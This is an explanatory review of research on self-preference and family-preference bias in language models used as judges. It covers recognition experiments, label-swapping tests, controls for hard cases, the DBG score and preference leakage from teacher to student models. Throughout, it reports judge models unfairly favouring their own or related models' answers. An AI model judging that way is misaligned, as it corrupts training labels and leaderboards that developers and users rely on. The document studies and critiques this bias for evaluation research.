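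Wataoka and colleagues could calculate perplexity for the six open judges but not for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. To include stronger models, they added Llama 2 and Llama 3, which also favoured predictable answers more than people did. But Chatbot Arena's data had no human votes on those models' answers, so the test could not show whether they favoured their own. The familiarity explanation for GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score, is therefore extrapolated from other models. The researchers suggest a somewhat different cause for GPT-4. Its disagreements with people were often about style, as in the blue-items example, and they think it may choose between answers of similar quality by how closely they follow the policies it learned in training. GPT-4 would probably find such answers predictable too, but it could prefer them because they follow the policies, not because they are predictable.

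### What newer judges show

OpenAI has replaced the GPT-4 used in these studies several times, and the small open judges are even more dated. Comparing judges with Chatbot Arena votes is still common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) did so with GPT-4.1, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5, and found that uncorrected verdicts from model judges can rank models differently from human votes. This result doesn't show which models' answers benefit. Ansari and colleagues address that question in their 2026 blind rankings by comparing judges with one another.

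Some early results for particular models have not held up. Spiliopoulou and colleagues, whose statistical model accounts for a judge's leniency, found self-preference in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had looked neutral in both earlier studies. They found almost none in Claude v2, the successor to the judge with the largest gap on MT-Bench. For their human scores, they averaged the ratings of three trained annotators, which should reduce the effect of stray votes.

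Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference in OpenAI's later models using test results instead of human preferences. They had judges decide whether programs would pass specific tests, then ran the tests. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failing code by the rate at which it wrongly passed failing code from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was 20. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so this ratio compares small error rates, and a strong model's coding mistakes may be harder to spot. When they grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups shown for GPT-5 in their main analysis.

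Familiarity now looks like a partial explanation at best. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges choosing between answers in different languages and found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference, which accounts for roughly 9–16% of the variation in preference. The judges also still favored some languages over others when the difference in perplexity was the same.

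Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity explains self-preference in nine open models. They looked only at the quarter of texts most predictable to each judge, which contains most of its own answers. If familiarity were the whole cause, the ratio there should have been close to 1. It was 1.48 for programs, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple instructions such as avoiding commas, where the uncertainty range included 1. The test does not rule familiarity out, because a judge's own answers could still be the most predictable ones within that quarter. For programs, self-recognition separated the cases more clearly, with a ratio of 1.88 when the judge identified the code as its own and 0.72 when it did not. Neither analysis included GPT-5, the judge with the highest ratio, so the familiarity explanation remains untested on it.

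## Whether judges recognise their own summaries, and how much bias survived a 2026 re-test

A judge may favour its own answers because it recognises them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this explanation on summaries of news articles in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They found that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. In 2026, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the preference test with a control for hard cases, and GPT-4 no longer appeared to favour its own summaries.

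### Two questions about the same pair of summaries

The researchers took 1,000 news articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include human-written summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarise them. They asked for one sentence of at most 30 words for XSUM and three or four short highlights for CNN/DailyMail. They then removed bullet points and standardised punctuation and capital letters so that formatting would not reveal the author.

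Each model then read an article with two unnamed summaries, one of its own and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, the researchers asked which summary it had written and which it preferred. The model could answer only "1" or "2", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its own summary. They repeated each question with the summaries in reverse order and averaged the two probabilities. Guessing would produce a score of 0.5.

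| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, XSUM | 0.672 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | 0.747 | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| Preference, XSUM | 0.705 | 0.582 | 0.511 |
| Preference, CNN/DailyMail | 0.912 | 0.431 | 0.505 |

Only GPT-4 clearly recognised its own summaries, with a reported accuracy of 73.5%. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 scored close to chance, largely because of position bias. When the order of the summaries changed, Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 58%, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

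Recognition was harder without a second summary for comparison. When shown one summary and asked whether it had written it, GPT-4 nearly always answered no, even when it had. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer yes, whether a model or a person had written the summary. Still, only GPT-4's confidence differed appreciably between its own summaries and others. A judge that reads a whole response pool in one prompt, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, has an easier task because it can compare the responses.

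### Whether GPT-4's preference was earned

For the conference version of the paper, Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 people with humanities degrees to compare the models' summaries. Three of them judged each of 300 pairs. The human judges preferred GPT-4's summary to GPT-3.5's in 57% of judgments and to Llama 2's in 63%. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries much more strongly, which the researchers take as a sign that quality alone does not explain its preference.

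GPT-4's scores also cover human-written summaries, which the annotators did not judge, so the two sets of results are not fully comparable. But if the three alternatives had equal weight, GPT-4 must have scored at least about 0.87 against the two models on CNN/DailyMail to reach an average of 0.912, even if it always preferred its own summary to the human one. That is far above the annotators' 60% or so. On XSUM, the same calculation allows a score as low as 0.56, so it doesn't prove that GPT-4 favoured its own summaries more than the annotators did. GPT-4's steadier verdicts could also explain part of the gap on CNN/DailyMail, as on MT-Bench.

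The paper's first version used an argument that needs no human votes. If one model gives its own summaries 0.7 against a second model's, and the second gives its own 0.5 against the first's, the scores add up to 1.2. Two judges who agreed would reach exactly 1. The excess of 0.2 is the difference between the two judges' scores for the same text, so this is a fixed-answer comparison with one outside judge. The researchers found an excess for every pair of models. But a judge that chooses by position gives every summary about 0.5, whatever its quality. If GPT-4 correctly gave its own summary 0.9 against Llama 2's, and Llama 2 picked by position, the total would be 1.4 without either model favouring itself.

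### Training a model to recognise itself

To find out whether recognition leads to preference, the researchers changed how well models recognised their own summaries and measured how much the models preferred them. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on up to 500 examples of the authorship question with the correct answers, then tested them on other articles. As controls, they trained other copies to choose the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, or to give an answer that ignored the text.

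GPT-3.5's scores on CNN/DailyMail show the pattern:

| Training given to GPT-3.5 | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Recognition, on XSUM | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Choose the more readable summary | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Choose the longer summary | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Choose the summary with more vowels | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.500 | 0.500 |

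The two scores moved together in both directions, and training on one collection carried over to the other. The evidence from Llama 2 was weaker. The paper reports over 90% recognition accuracy for both models after training on 500 examples, but Llama 2's published scores after that training range only from 0.454 to 0.793. On XSUM, its accuracy reaches about 89% if one excludes the pairs where its answer changed with the order of the summaries.

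Panickssery and colleagues considered whether training had improved the models' summaries, which would justify a stronger preference for them. They found no improvement, as judges gave the new summaries an average score of 0.46 against the old ones. Some training runs also damaged the models' ability to write summaries.

A stronger objection is that a model trained on hundreds of prompts in one format may learn to apply one rule whatever the question is. The authorship and preference prompts have the same layout, instructions and two permitted answers, and differ mainly in the question. This seems to have happened in the length control. GPT-3.5's scores fell to 0.169 when it was asked which summary it had written and 0.188 when it was asked which it preferred, as one would expect if it chose the longer summary both times and its own was usually shorter. A model trained on authorship may likewise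 have kept answering the authorship question when asked for its preference.

The researchers interpret the length result differently. If a model recognises its own text partly by its length, training on length will also change recognition, and the control then supports their account. Another task also provides some support. They had GPT-3.5 score XSUM summaries one at a time from 1 to 5. Before training, its own summaries received 0.528 of the combined score for its summaries and the human-written ones. That share rose to 0.753 after training on authorship, but it also rose to 0.617 after training on readability, so recognition training was not the only kind that raised it.

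Even before training, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer a summary more strongly when it was more confident that it had written it. The researchers compared confidence and preference pair by pair and found a Kendall's τ of 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail, where 1 means two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated. But the preference could be driving the confidence, since a model with no idea which summary it wrote may name the one it thinks is better. The test of whether training improved the summaries does not address this possibility.

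The first version of the paper states that the experiments cannot fully validate the causal claim. The claim is also a general one, that models better at recognising themselves favour themselves more. It does not establish that a judge prefers a particular summary because the judge has recognised it as its own.

### Swapping the authors' names

In a simpler experiment that needed no training, the researchers repeated the preference question with each summary followed by a label naming its author, then swapped the labels. The scores below are for the summary the judge actually wrote.

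| Summaries and labels | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, true labels | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| XSUM, swapped labels | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| CNN/DailyMail, true labels | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| CNN/DailyMail, swapped labels | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as theirs, even though the other model or a person had written it. On CNN/DailyMail, the labels made little difference, and GPT-4 still gave its own summary 0.89 when the label credited it to someone else. One possible reason for the difference is that XSUM summaries are single sentences, and two single sentences about the same story are often nearly interchangeable, so a label can more easily affect the choice.

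Because the labels named particular models, GPT-4 may have favoured the name "GPT-4" for its reputation, without treating it as its own. Neither recognition nor reputation explains Llama 2's results. Its score rose from about 0.51 without labels to between 0.82 and 0.97 with them, whether the labels were true or false.

The experiment shows that a stated author can influence a verdict, but not that a judge works out the author when none is stated. Chae and colleagues suggest that both cases depend on whether the judge attributes the work to itself, based on either a label or the text. They think the models' picks in their experiment without prose may not have been distinctive enough for any judge to recognise its own, which would explain why judges showed no clear self-preference when the picks were unlabelled.

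### Mixed evidence on self-recognition

How well models recognise their own writing in tests varies widely with the task. Panickssery and colleagues mention an earlier test on ten-sentence fables in which GPT-3.5 recognised its own work better than GPT-4, whose accuracy was below 50%.

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had models write "security questions", an idea borrowed from human identity checks, and tested whether each model could pick out its own answer from a set of alternatives. None of the ten models did so consistently. The models tended to choose whichever answer seemed best, regardless of which model had written it, and largely agreed on which models gave the best answers. This behaviour would make measured self-recognition correlate with self-preference even if no model could recognise its own answers.

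*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on one another's texts. Most scored below 90% when asked whether a text was their own. If one text in ten was its own, a model could score roughly 90% by always answering no. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models were close to chance.

Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter chat model gave a more positive result. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), researchers had it continue the opening of a human text and later asked it to tell its continuation from the original or from another model's. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), the chat model succeeded on several kinds of task, while the base model, before its training as an assistant, did poorly. The researchers also found a direction in the chat model's internal activations that they could use to make it claim or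 deny having written a text. This method can alter recognition without the training on near-identical prompts that makes the summary experiment hard to interpret.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model might recognise its own text by checking whether it matches the intentions in the model's earlier activations. This would not explain how GPT-4 recognised a summary it had written in a separate session, because those activations are not available in a new conversation.

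### A control for cases the judge finds hard

The summary experiments left open how much of GPT-4's preference was a mistake, and how much of any mistake came from favouring itself. The control by Roytburg and colleagues, which sets a judge's votes for its own inferior answer against its votes for another model's, works as follows:

1. Take a prompt on which the reference verdict puts the judge's answer below a rival's.
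2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the rival's, averaged over both orders.
3. Find another model whose answer to that prompt also lost to the same rival.
4. Put this substitute in place of the judge's answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for it.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

If several models' answers qualify as substitutes, the researchers average over them. The average over all prompts is then

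$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\Big[s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)\Big]$$

where $s_J$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for the first of the two answers in brackets. $o_J$ is the judge's own answer to prompt $x$, $o_R$ the rival's and $o_K$ the substitute, and $N$ is the number of prompts on which both $o_J$ and $o_K$ lost. A positive value means that the judge supports its own inferior answer more than it supports an inferior answer by someone else.

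In the 59 CNN/DailyMail cases where GPT-4's own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 gave it an average probability of 49.2%, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. The published difference between this figure and the one for substitute summaries from other models is −17.8 points, so GPT-4 must have given the substitutes about 67.0%. It was more willing to vote for other models' inferior summaries than for its own, so the 49.2% is not evidence of self-preference.

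### What remained after the subtraction

The researchers applied the control to nine datasets and 16 models, repeating the experiments of four earlier studies. In the selected results below, the first column of figures shows what a study without the control would have reported.

| Judge | Task | Votes for own inferior answer | Left after the control | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |
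| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 46.8% | −22.2 | 114 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM summaries | 50.0% | −19.8 | 173 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | MATH-500 (mathematics) | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | MMLU (multiple choice) | 62.0% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | MBPP+ (programming) | 25.8% | 10.3 | 45 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | MMLU | 67.6% | 17.1 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | MBPP+ | 15.3% | 0.5 | 56 |
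| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH-500 | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 |

According to the paper's abstract, the control could reduce "measurement error" by 89.6%. In the introduction, 89.6% is instead the share of measured self-preference that judges' uncertainty accounts for. The conclusion puts the remainder at 10.4%, after tests on 37,448 pairs. The abstract gives 51% as the share of earlier findings that stay statistically significant, while the introduction gives 50% as the share that lose significance.

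The full table of results lists 54 combinations of judge and task, covering about 23,400 cases. Of these combinations, 28 (52%) still show significant self-preference. The 89.6% figure is the average reduction over the 50 combinations that do not involve news summaries. Including the four summary results raises the average to 93.5%.

Both averages count each combination equally, whether it has 20 cases or 2,000, and treat a result that turns negative as a reduction of more than 100%. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, went from 18.7% to −12.6 points on MMLU, a reduction of 167%, which offsets the bias that remains in other judges. The averages therefore don't mean that a typical judge keeps about a tenth of its bias. The starting figures also overstate the bias, because they include votes that a judge would cast by guessing.

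For training data, the uncorrected figures still matter, since each wrong vote is a wrong label whether or not it reflects self-preference.

The researchers also measured how uncertain the judges were, using the entropy of their votes, which is highest when a judge gives each answer 50%. Judges were about as uncertain with a substitute as with their own answer (the correlation was 0.85), and the researchers take this as further evidence that difficulty drives many of the votes. But it is weak evidence against self-preference, because a judge that gives its own answer 60% and a substitute 40% favours its own answer, yet has the same entropy both times.

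### How far to trust the results for GPT-4

The negative figures for GPT-4 depend on which summaries counted as inferior, and GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, made those judgments. The researchers first tuned its prompt against a small set of human judgments. They argue that a model outside the test cannot show self-preference, which is true, but it can still show family preference by favouring summaries from a related model.

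If GPT-5.2 did favour OpenAI's summaries, the subtraction would give too low a figure for GPT-4 in both kinds of comparison. Against a human-written or Llama 2 summary, GPT-4's summary would win some close comparisons it should have lost. The test would be left with cases where GPT-4's summary was plainly worse, and GPT-4 would be less likely to vote for it. Against GPT-3.5's summary, some substitutes would lose comparisons they should have won, so GPT-4 would be right to vote for them. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, so it is unclear whether it could account for a gap of about 20 points.

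None of the substitutes came from OpenAI. For GPT-4, they were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, and for GPT-3.5 they were three much smaller models from the Llama and Hermes series. The control therefore did not subtract a preference for OpenAI's models, though it could have subtracted some preference for a wider family of models if any of the substitutes had learned from GPT-4's text.

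The quality of the substitutes' summaries is a bigger concern. GPT-4's three substitutes are all newer than GPT-4, and their summaries may have lost to the same rival by much smaller margins than GPT-4's own. A fair judge would then support the substitutes more often, and the result would be negative even if GPT-4 had no bias against itself. Roytburg and colleagues show that judges and their substitutes have similar win rates overall across their datasets, but their closer checks on the choice of substitutes cover only mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, not summaries.

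The re-test therefore removes most of the support for the claim that GPT-4 unfairly favoured its own summaries, but it does not show that GPT-4 was fair. It also did not repeat the training or label experiments, so those findings remain. Telling GPT-4 who wrote a summary can change its verdict on XSUM, and training GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries changes its preference, whatever the explanation.

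### Why larger models kept more of the bias

The positive results are easier to trust where a computer can check the answers. On MMLU, the difference grew steadily with the size of the Qwen 2.5 model, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B. Larger models also make fewer mistakes, so their figures are based on few cases, only 20 for Qwen 2.5 72B on MATH-500.

In these experiments, the substitutes could include models from the judge's own family. If a Qwen judge also favoured other Qwen models, subtracting its support for them would understate its self-preference. The researchers repeated the analysis without those models, and the average difference changed by only about 0.3 percentage points. That average covers many judges, so the effect could still be larger in one family.

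A judge may also favour its own wrong answer because it still rates that answer as correct. If Qwen wrongly rates B as the answer to a question, it may vote for any text that argues for B, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers used only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, Qwen 2.5 72B's difference fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 (standard error 2.5), while Qwen 2.5 32B's hardly changed, at 11.8. Agreement with the wrong answer seems to explain part of the 72B model's result, but not all of it.

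The evidence is weaker when the substitutes come only from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Qwen 2.5 72B again had a difference of 7.9 points, with a standard error of 3.8. The difference fell to 3.9 points for Qwen 2.5 32B and 2.1 for Llama 3.3 70B, both too close to zero to count as evidence of self-preference.

Letting the judges reason before they voted did not reliably help. Llama 3.3 70B's difference on MMLU fell from 23.3 points without reasoning to 9.7 with it, but Qwen 2.5 14B's difference on MATH-500 rose from −2.8 points to 18.4.

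## Favouring relatives: shared style and shared training data

Vicuna, Alpaca and many later open models learned from the replies of OpenAI models, so a pool can contain text related to GPT-4's even when GPT-4 wrote none of it. If judges favour models trained on replies from their own developer's models, or other models from that developer, the bias affects more pairs than those containing the judge's own answers.

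### Judges and models from the same developer

Awuni and colleagues, whose judges never saw their own text, found that judges from all four model families favoured their relatives. The preference was 8.4 percentage points for Google's Gemma, 7.6 each for Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama. The average of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard judged by a model. On the pairs where two human annotators agreed, adding their verdict to the statistical model left the family effect almost unchanged, moving it from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. People tend to agree on the clearer cases, so this check is weaker evidence about close ones.

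Spiliopoulou and colleagues found family preference in GPT judges as well as the Claude judges, but not in Mistral judges. In the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, judges placed their own family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from outside the family did, although that average includes each judge's own answer.

Other tests found little sign that judges favour their relatives. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges gave smaller models of their own families win rates 3.80% and 2.63% higher than the other judges did, while the Qwen judge gave its relative a rate 2.78% lower. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 score explanations of the inner workings of neural networks, and reports no consistent advantage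 for a judge's own family. On description quality, Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 was 0.12 under the GPT judge and 0.09 under the Gemini judge, so neither favoured itself. On task accuracy, the lead was 0.12 under the GPT judge and 0.23 under the Gemini judge, as one would expect if each favoured itself.

### The DBG score

For chat answers, which rarely have a checkable solution, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed the DBG score: the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a reference verdict gives them. Their reference verdict is the majority vote of three outside models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In symbols,

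$$\mathrm{DBG}_A=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta+b_A)-\sigma(\delta)\big]$$

where $\delta$ is how much better judge $A$'s answer to prompt $x$ is than its rival's, $b_A$ is the bonus that $A$ adds to its own answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Without a bonus, the two terms cancel whatever the quality gap. The same bonus moves the score less when one answer is far better, because the logistic curve flattens at both ends.

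The researchers used 500 AlpacaEval prompts and averaged each judge's verdicts over both answer orders. Human annotators agreed with the panel on 74% of a sample, and the win rates from their judgments were within three points of the panel's. The table shows selected results.

| Judge | Rival | Judge's win rate for itself | Panel's win rate for the judge | DBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 66.0% | 51.4% | 14.6 |
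| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Gemma 2 9B, chat | 61.0% | 48.6% | 12.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 59.7% | 52.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 54.0% | 47.9% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | Qwen 2.5 72B, chat | 50.0% | 45.5% | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, chat | Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 70B, base | 49.5% | 27.9% | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 43.8% | 18.2% | 25.6 |
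| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Llama 3.1 8B, base | 82.0% | 81.8% | 0.2 |

If a judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of the prompts, the score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the small values could be due to chance.

The two largest scores probably reflect guessing more than favouritism. A judge that votes at random gives itself a win rate of 50%. The Llama 8B base model gave itself 49.5% against its larger sibling, and its score reached 21.6 because the panel gave it a much lower win rate. Guessing can't explain the scores in evenly matched pairs, since a random judge in Gemma's place would have scored about −1.

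Gemma's 14.6 may be too low. Google develops both Gemma and Gemini, so Gemini 1.5 Flash may have favoured Gemma's answers when it voted on the panel.

### Size, version and reasoning

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models favour themselves less. When Qwen 2.5 chat models were compared with Llama 3.1 70B, the DBG score was 41.7 for the 0.5-billion-parameter version and 2.1 for the 14-billion one. But the smaller model judges poorly and loses most comparisons. If the panel gave its answers fewer than 10% of the wins, random votes alone would produce a score above 40. Roytburg and colleagues, who subtract the effect of random votes, found the opposite trend in the same Qwen series on multiple-choice questions. Both results could hold if larger models guess less but favour their own answers more when those answers are wrong.

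Training a base model into a chat model had no consistent effect. Llama 8B's score was far lower after that training (last two rows of the table). Qwen 2.5 72B's base model, by contrast, underrated its own answers against its chat version's, giving itself 5.7% of the wins when the panel gave it 18.5%.

To test the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared three models built on Qwen 2.5 32B, each against Llama 3.1 70B. The ordinary chat model scored 2.6, while the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and QwQ, scored 4.8 and 0.6 respectively. These differences are too small to rank the three, and QwQ had little room for a higher score because the panel already gave it 92.4% of the wins.

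### Rewriting every answer in one style

If judges favour a familiar style, giving all the answers the same style should reduce the bias. Chen and colleagues tested this by having each judge compare its own answers with those from the other size of the same model. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both sets of answers in an "attractive" style and then in a "humorous" one. It was removed from the panel for this test, so the starting scores differ slightly from those above.

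| Judge | DBG, original answers | Attractive | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 3.3 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 18.7 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, base | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 4.8 | −3.5 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 8.6 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, chat | 2.0 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 8.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

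The researchers conclude that a uniform style reduces self-preference but does not eliminate it. The evidence that it helps is weaker than that suggests. The largest fall in the gap between a judge's figure and the panel's, from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, occurred because the panel's figure for the Llama 8B base model's answers rose from 30.8% to 42.6% after the rewriting. The model had not become a fairer judge, since it gave itself 49.5% of the wins before the rewriting and 49.8% after it.

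The small chat models are a better test because they weren't just splitting their votes. Llama 8B kept nearly all of its bias and Qwen 7B kept about two-thirds. Rewriting also seems to have changed more than style. Chen and colleagues found that the rewritten texts stayed close to the originals in a numerical representation of meaning, but the panel saw a much smaller quality gap between large and small models afterwards.

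### Training two models on the same data

In their other intervention, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same public conversation dataset, UltraChat-200k. The last column below is the win rate the Llama judge gave Llama's answers minus the win rate the Qwen judge gave the same answers, so it does not depend on the panel.

| Versions compared | Llama's DBG | Qwen's DBG | Gap between the two judges |
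|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 10.5 | 2.1 | 12.6 points |
| Both fine-tuned on UltraChat | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| The developers' own chat versions | 6.1 | 7.6 | 13.7 |

Training on the same data closed about three-quarters of the gap. This is stronger evidence than the rewriting test provides, but it comes from one pair of models and one dataset.

However, the gap can shrink without either judge becoming fairer. Shared training may have led each model to favour the other's answers as much as its own. A third model's answers would then still be at a disadvantage, but the comparison did not include a third model.

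### What the attention analysis can't show

Chen and colleagues also looked inside the judges for a cause of self-preference. A language model uses attention weights to determine how much each earlier token influences what it computes next. Chen and colleagues averaged the weights that the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B placed on their own and each other's answers. Both versions put more weight on the chat version's answers, but each put more weight on its own answers than the other version did. They suggest that this contributes to self-preference.

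A judge may attend closely to a passage because it contains an error, so high attention does not show approval. The researchers did not alter the weights to see whether the verdicts changed, so the pattern could be a by-product of familiar text. The pattern also does not match the verdicts in this pair. Both versions attended more to their own answers, but the base model's DBG score was 25.6 and the chat model's was 0.2.

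### Judges and their students

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on text the judges had written. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, starting from base models to avoid the influence of other teacher models. The three original models then acted as judges, comparing the fine-tuned models' answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

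For two students $i$ and $j$, let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that $j$'s teacher gives student $i$. The preference leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right),\qquad \bar W_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

where $\bar W_j$ is the corresponding average for student $j$. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. The midpoint is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. The same calculation for Gemini's student gives 16.9%, and the average of the two is 18.4%. In percentage points, the two judges were 18.3 apart on the same answers.

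| Pair of teachers | Score with Mistral students | Score with Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

These scores average the results from the two benchmarks. They can't show which of the two teachers is biased, so three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 questions. Gemini favoured its students most relative to the annotators' votes, and Llama least. The size of the effect also depends on the judging prompt. Rewording the prompt raised the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

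Li and colleagues then varied the relation between judge and teacher, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Who wrote the student's training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, answering the same prompts it had learned from | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, answering different prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same developer | 2.8% |

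The favour barely weakened when one student model was used to train another. A model in an open pool may therefore benefit from a GPT judge's favour even if its developers never used GPT outputs directly. The drop to 2.8% is harder to interpret because the judges in that row were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Poor judges would produce low scores even if they favoured their own students, since two judges voting at random would both give a win rate of 50%.

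The score rose with the share of a teacher's text in the training mixture, with no threshold below which it disappeared. It was much lower, at 5.2%, when the teachers only labelled pairs of responses and the students learned from those labels through DPO. Students therefore seem to pick up much more of a teacher's preferences by imitating its text than by learning from its choices.

The evidence from public leaderboards is slight. Three Vicuna models ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 judges, than on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote. That is a small shift in a list of about 40 models, and many other differences between the leaderboards could have caused it.

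### Models built from the same parts

Models can be related without having the same developer. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that accept images write captions for 4,500 pictures and score one another's captions. They put each judge's average scores on a common scale to remove differences in leniency, then did the same for the scores each captioning model received to remove differences in quality. A positive result means a judge, relative to its usual scores, rated a model's captions higher than the other judges did.

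All 12 models favoured their own captions. Four of them, Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision, come from different developers but use language models from the Qwen series. Among these four, 9 of the 12 scores that one model gave another were positive, the second-highest count for any of the 495 possible groups of four. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, nine or more would be positive about 7% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two of its successors. One reuses LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects images to text, and the other builds on resources from the first.

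GPT-4o's preference for its own captions was relatively low, at 0.55, when the judges also saw captions written by people. Only Qwen2.5-VL's was lower, at 0.49, pulled down by one extreme score from LLaVA-1.5. Without the human captions, GPT-4o's score rose to 1.08, still the third-lowest. InternVL2.5 scored about 3.0 in both settings, and the maximum with 12 judges is roughly 3.3.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, although they come from different developers. Koyama and colleagues can't tell whether shared training data or a similar design is responsible, because GPT-4o's developer discloses neither. The cause is also unclear for the Qwen-based group, because its members inherited both a design and a trained model.

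### Identity, style or shared mistakes

None of these experiments suggests that judges favour relatives because they recognise them. Li and colleagues asked each teacher to identify text by its students. Accuracy was between 30% and 53%, no better than guessing, yet the teachers still favoured their students. They were likely to fail at identification because they had no way of knowing which models had learned from their text.

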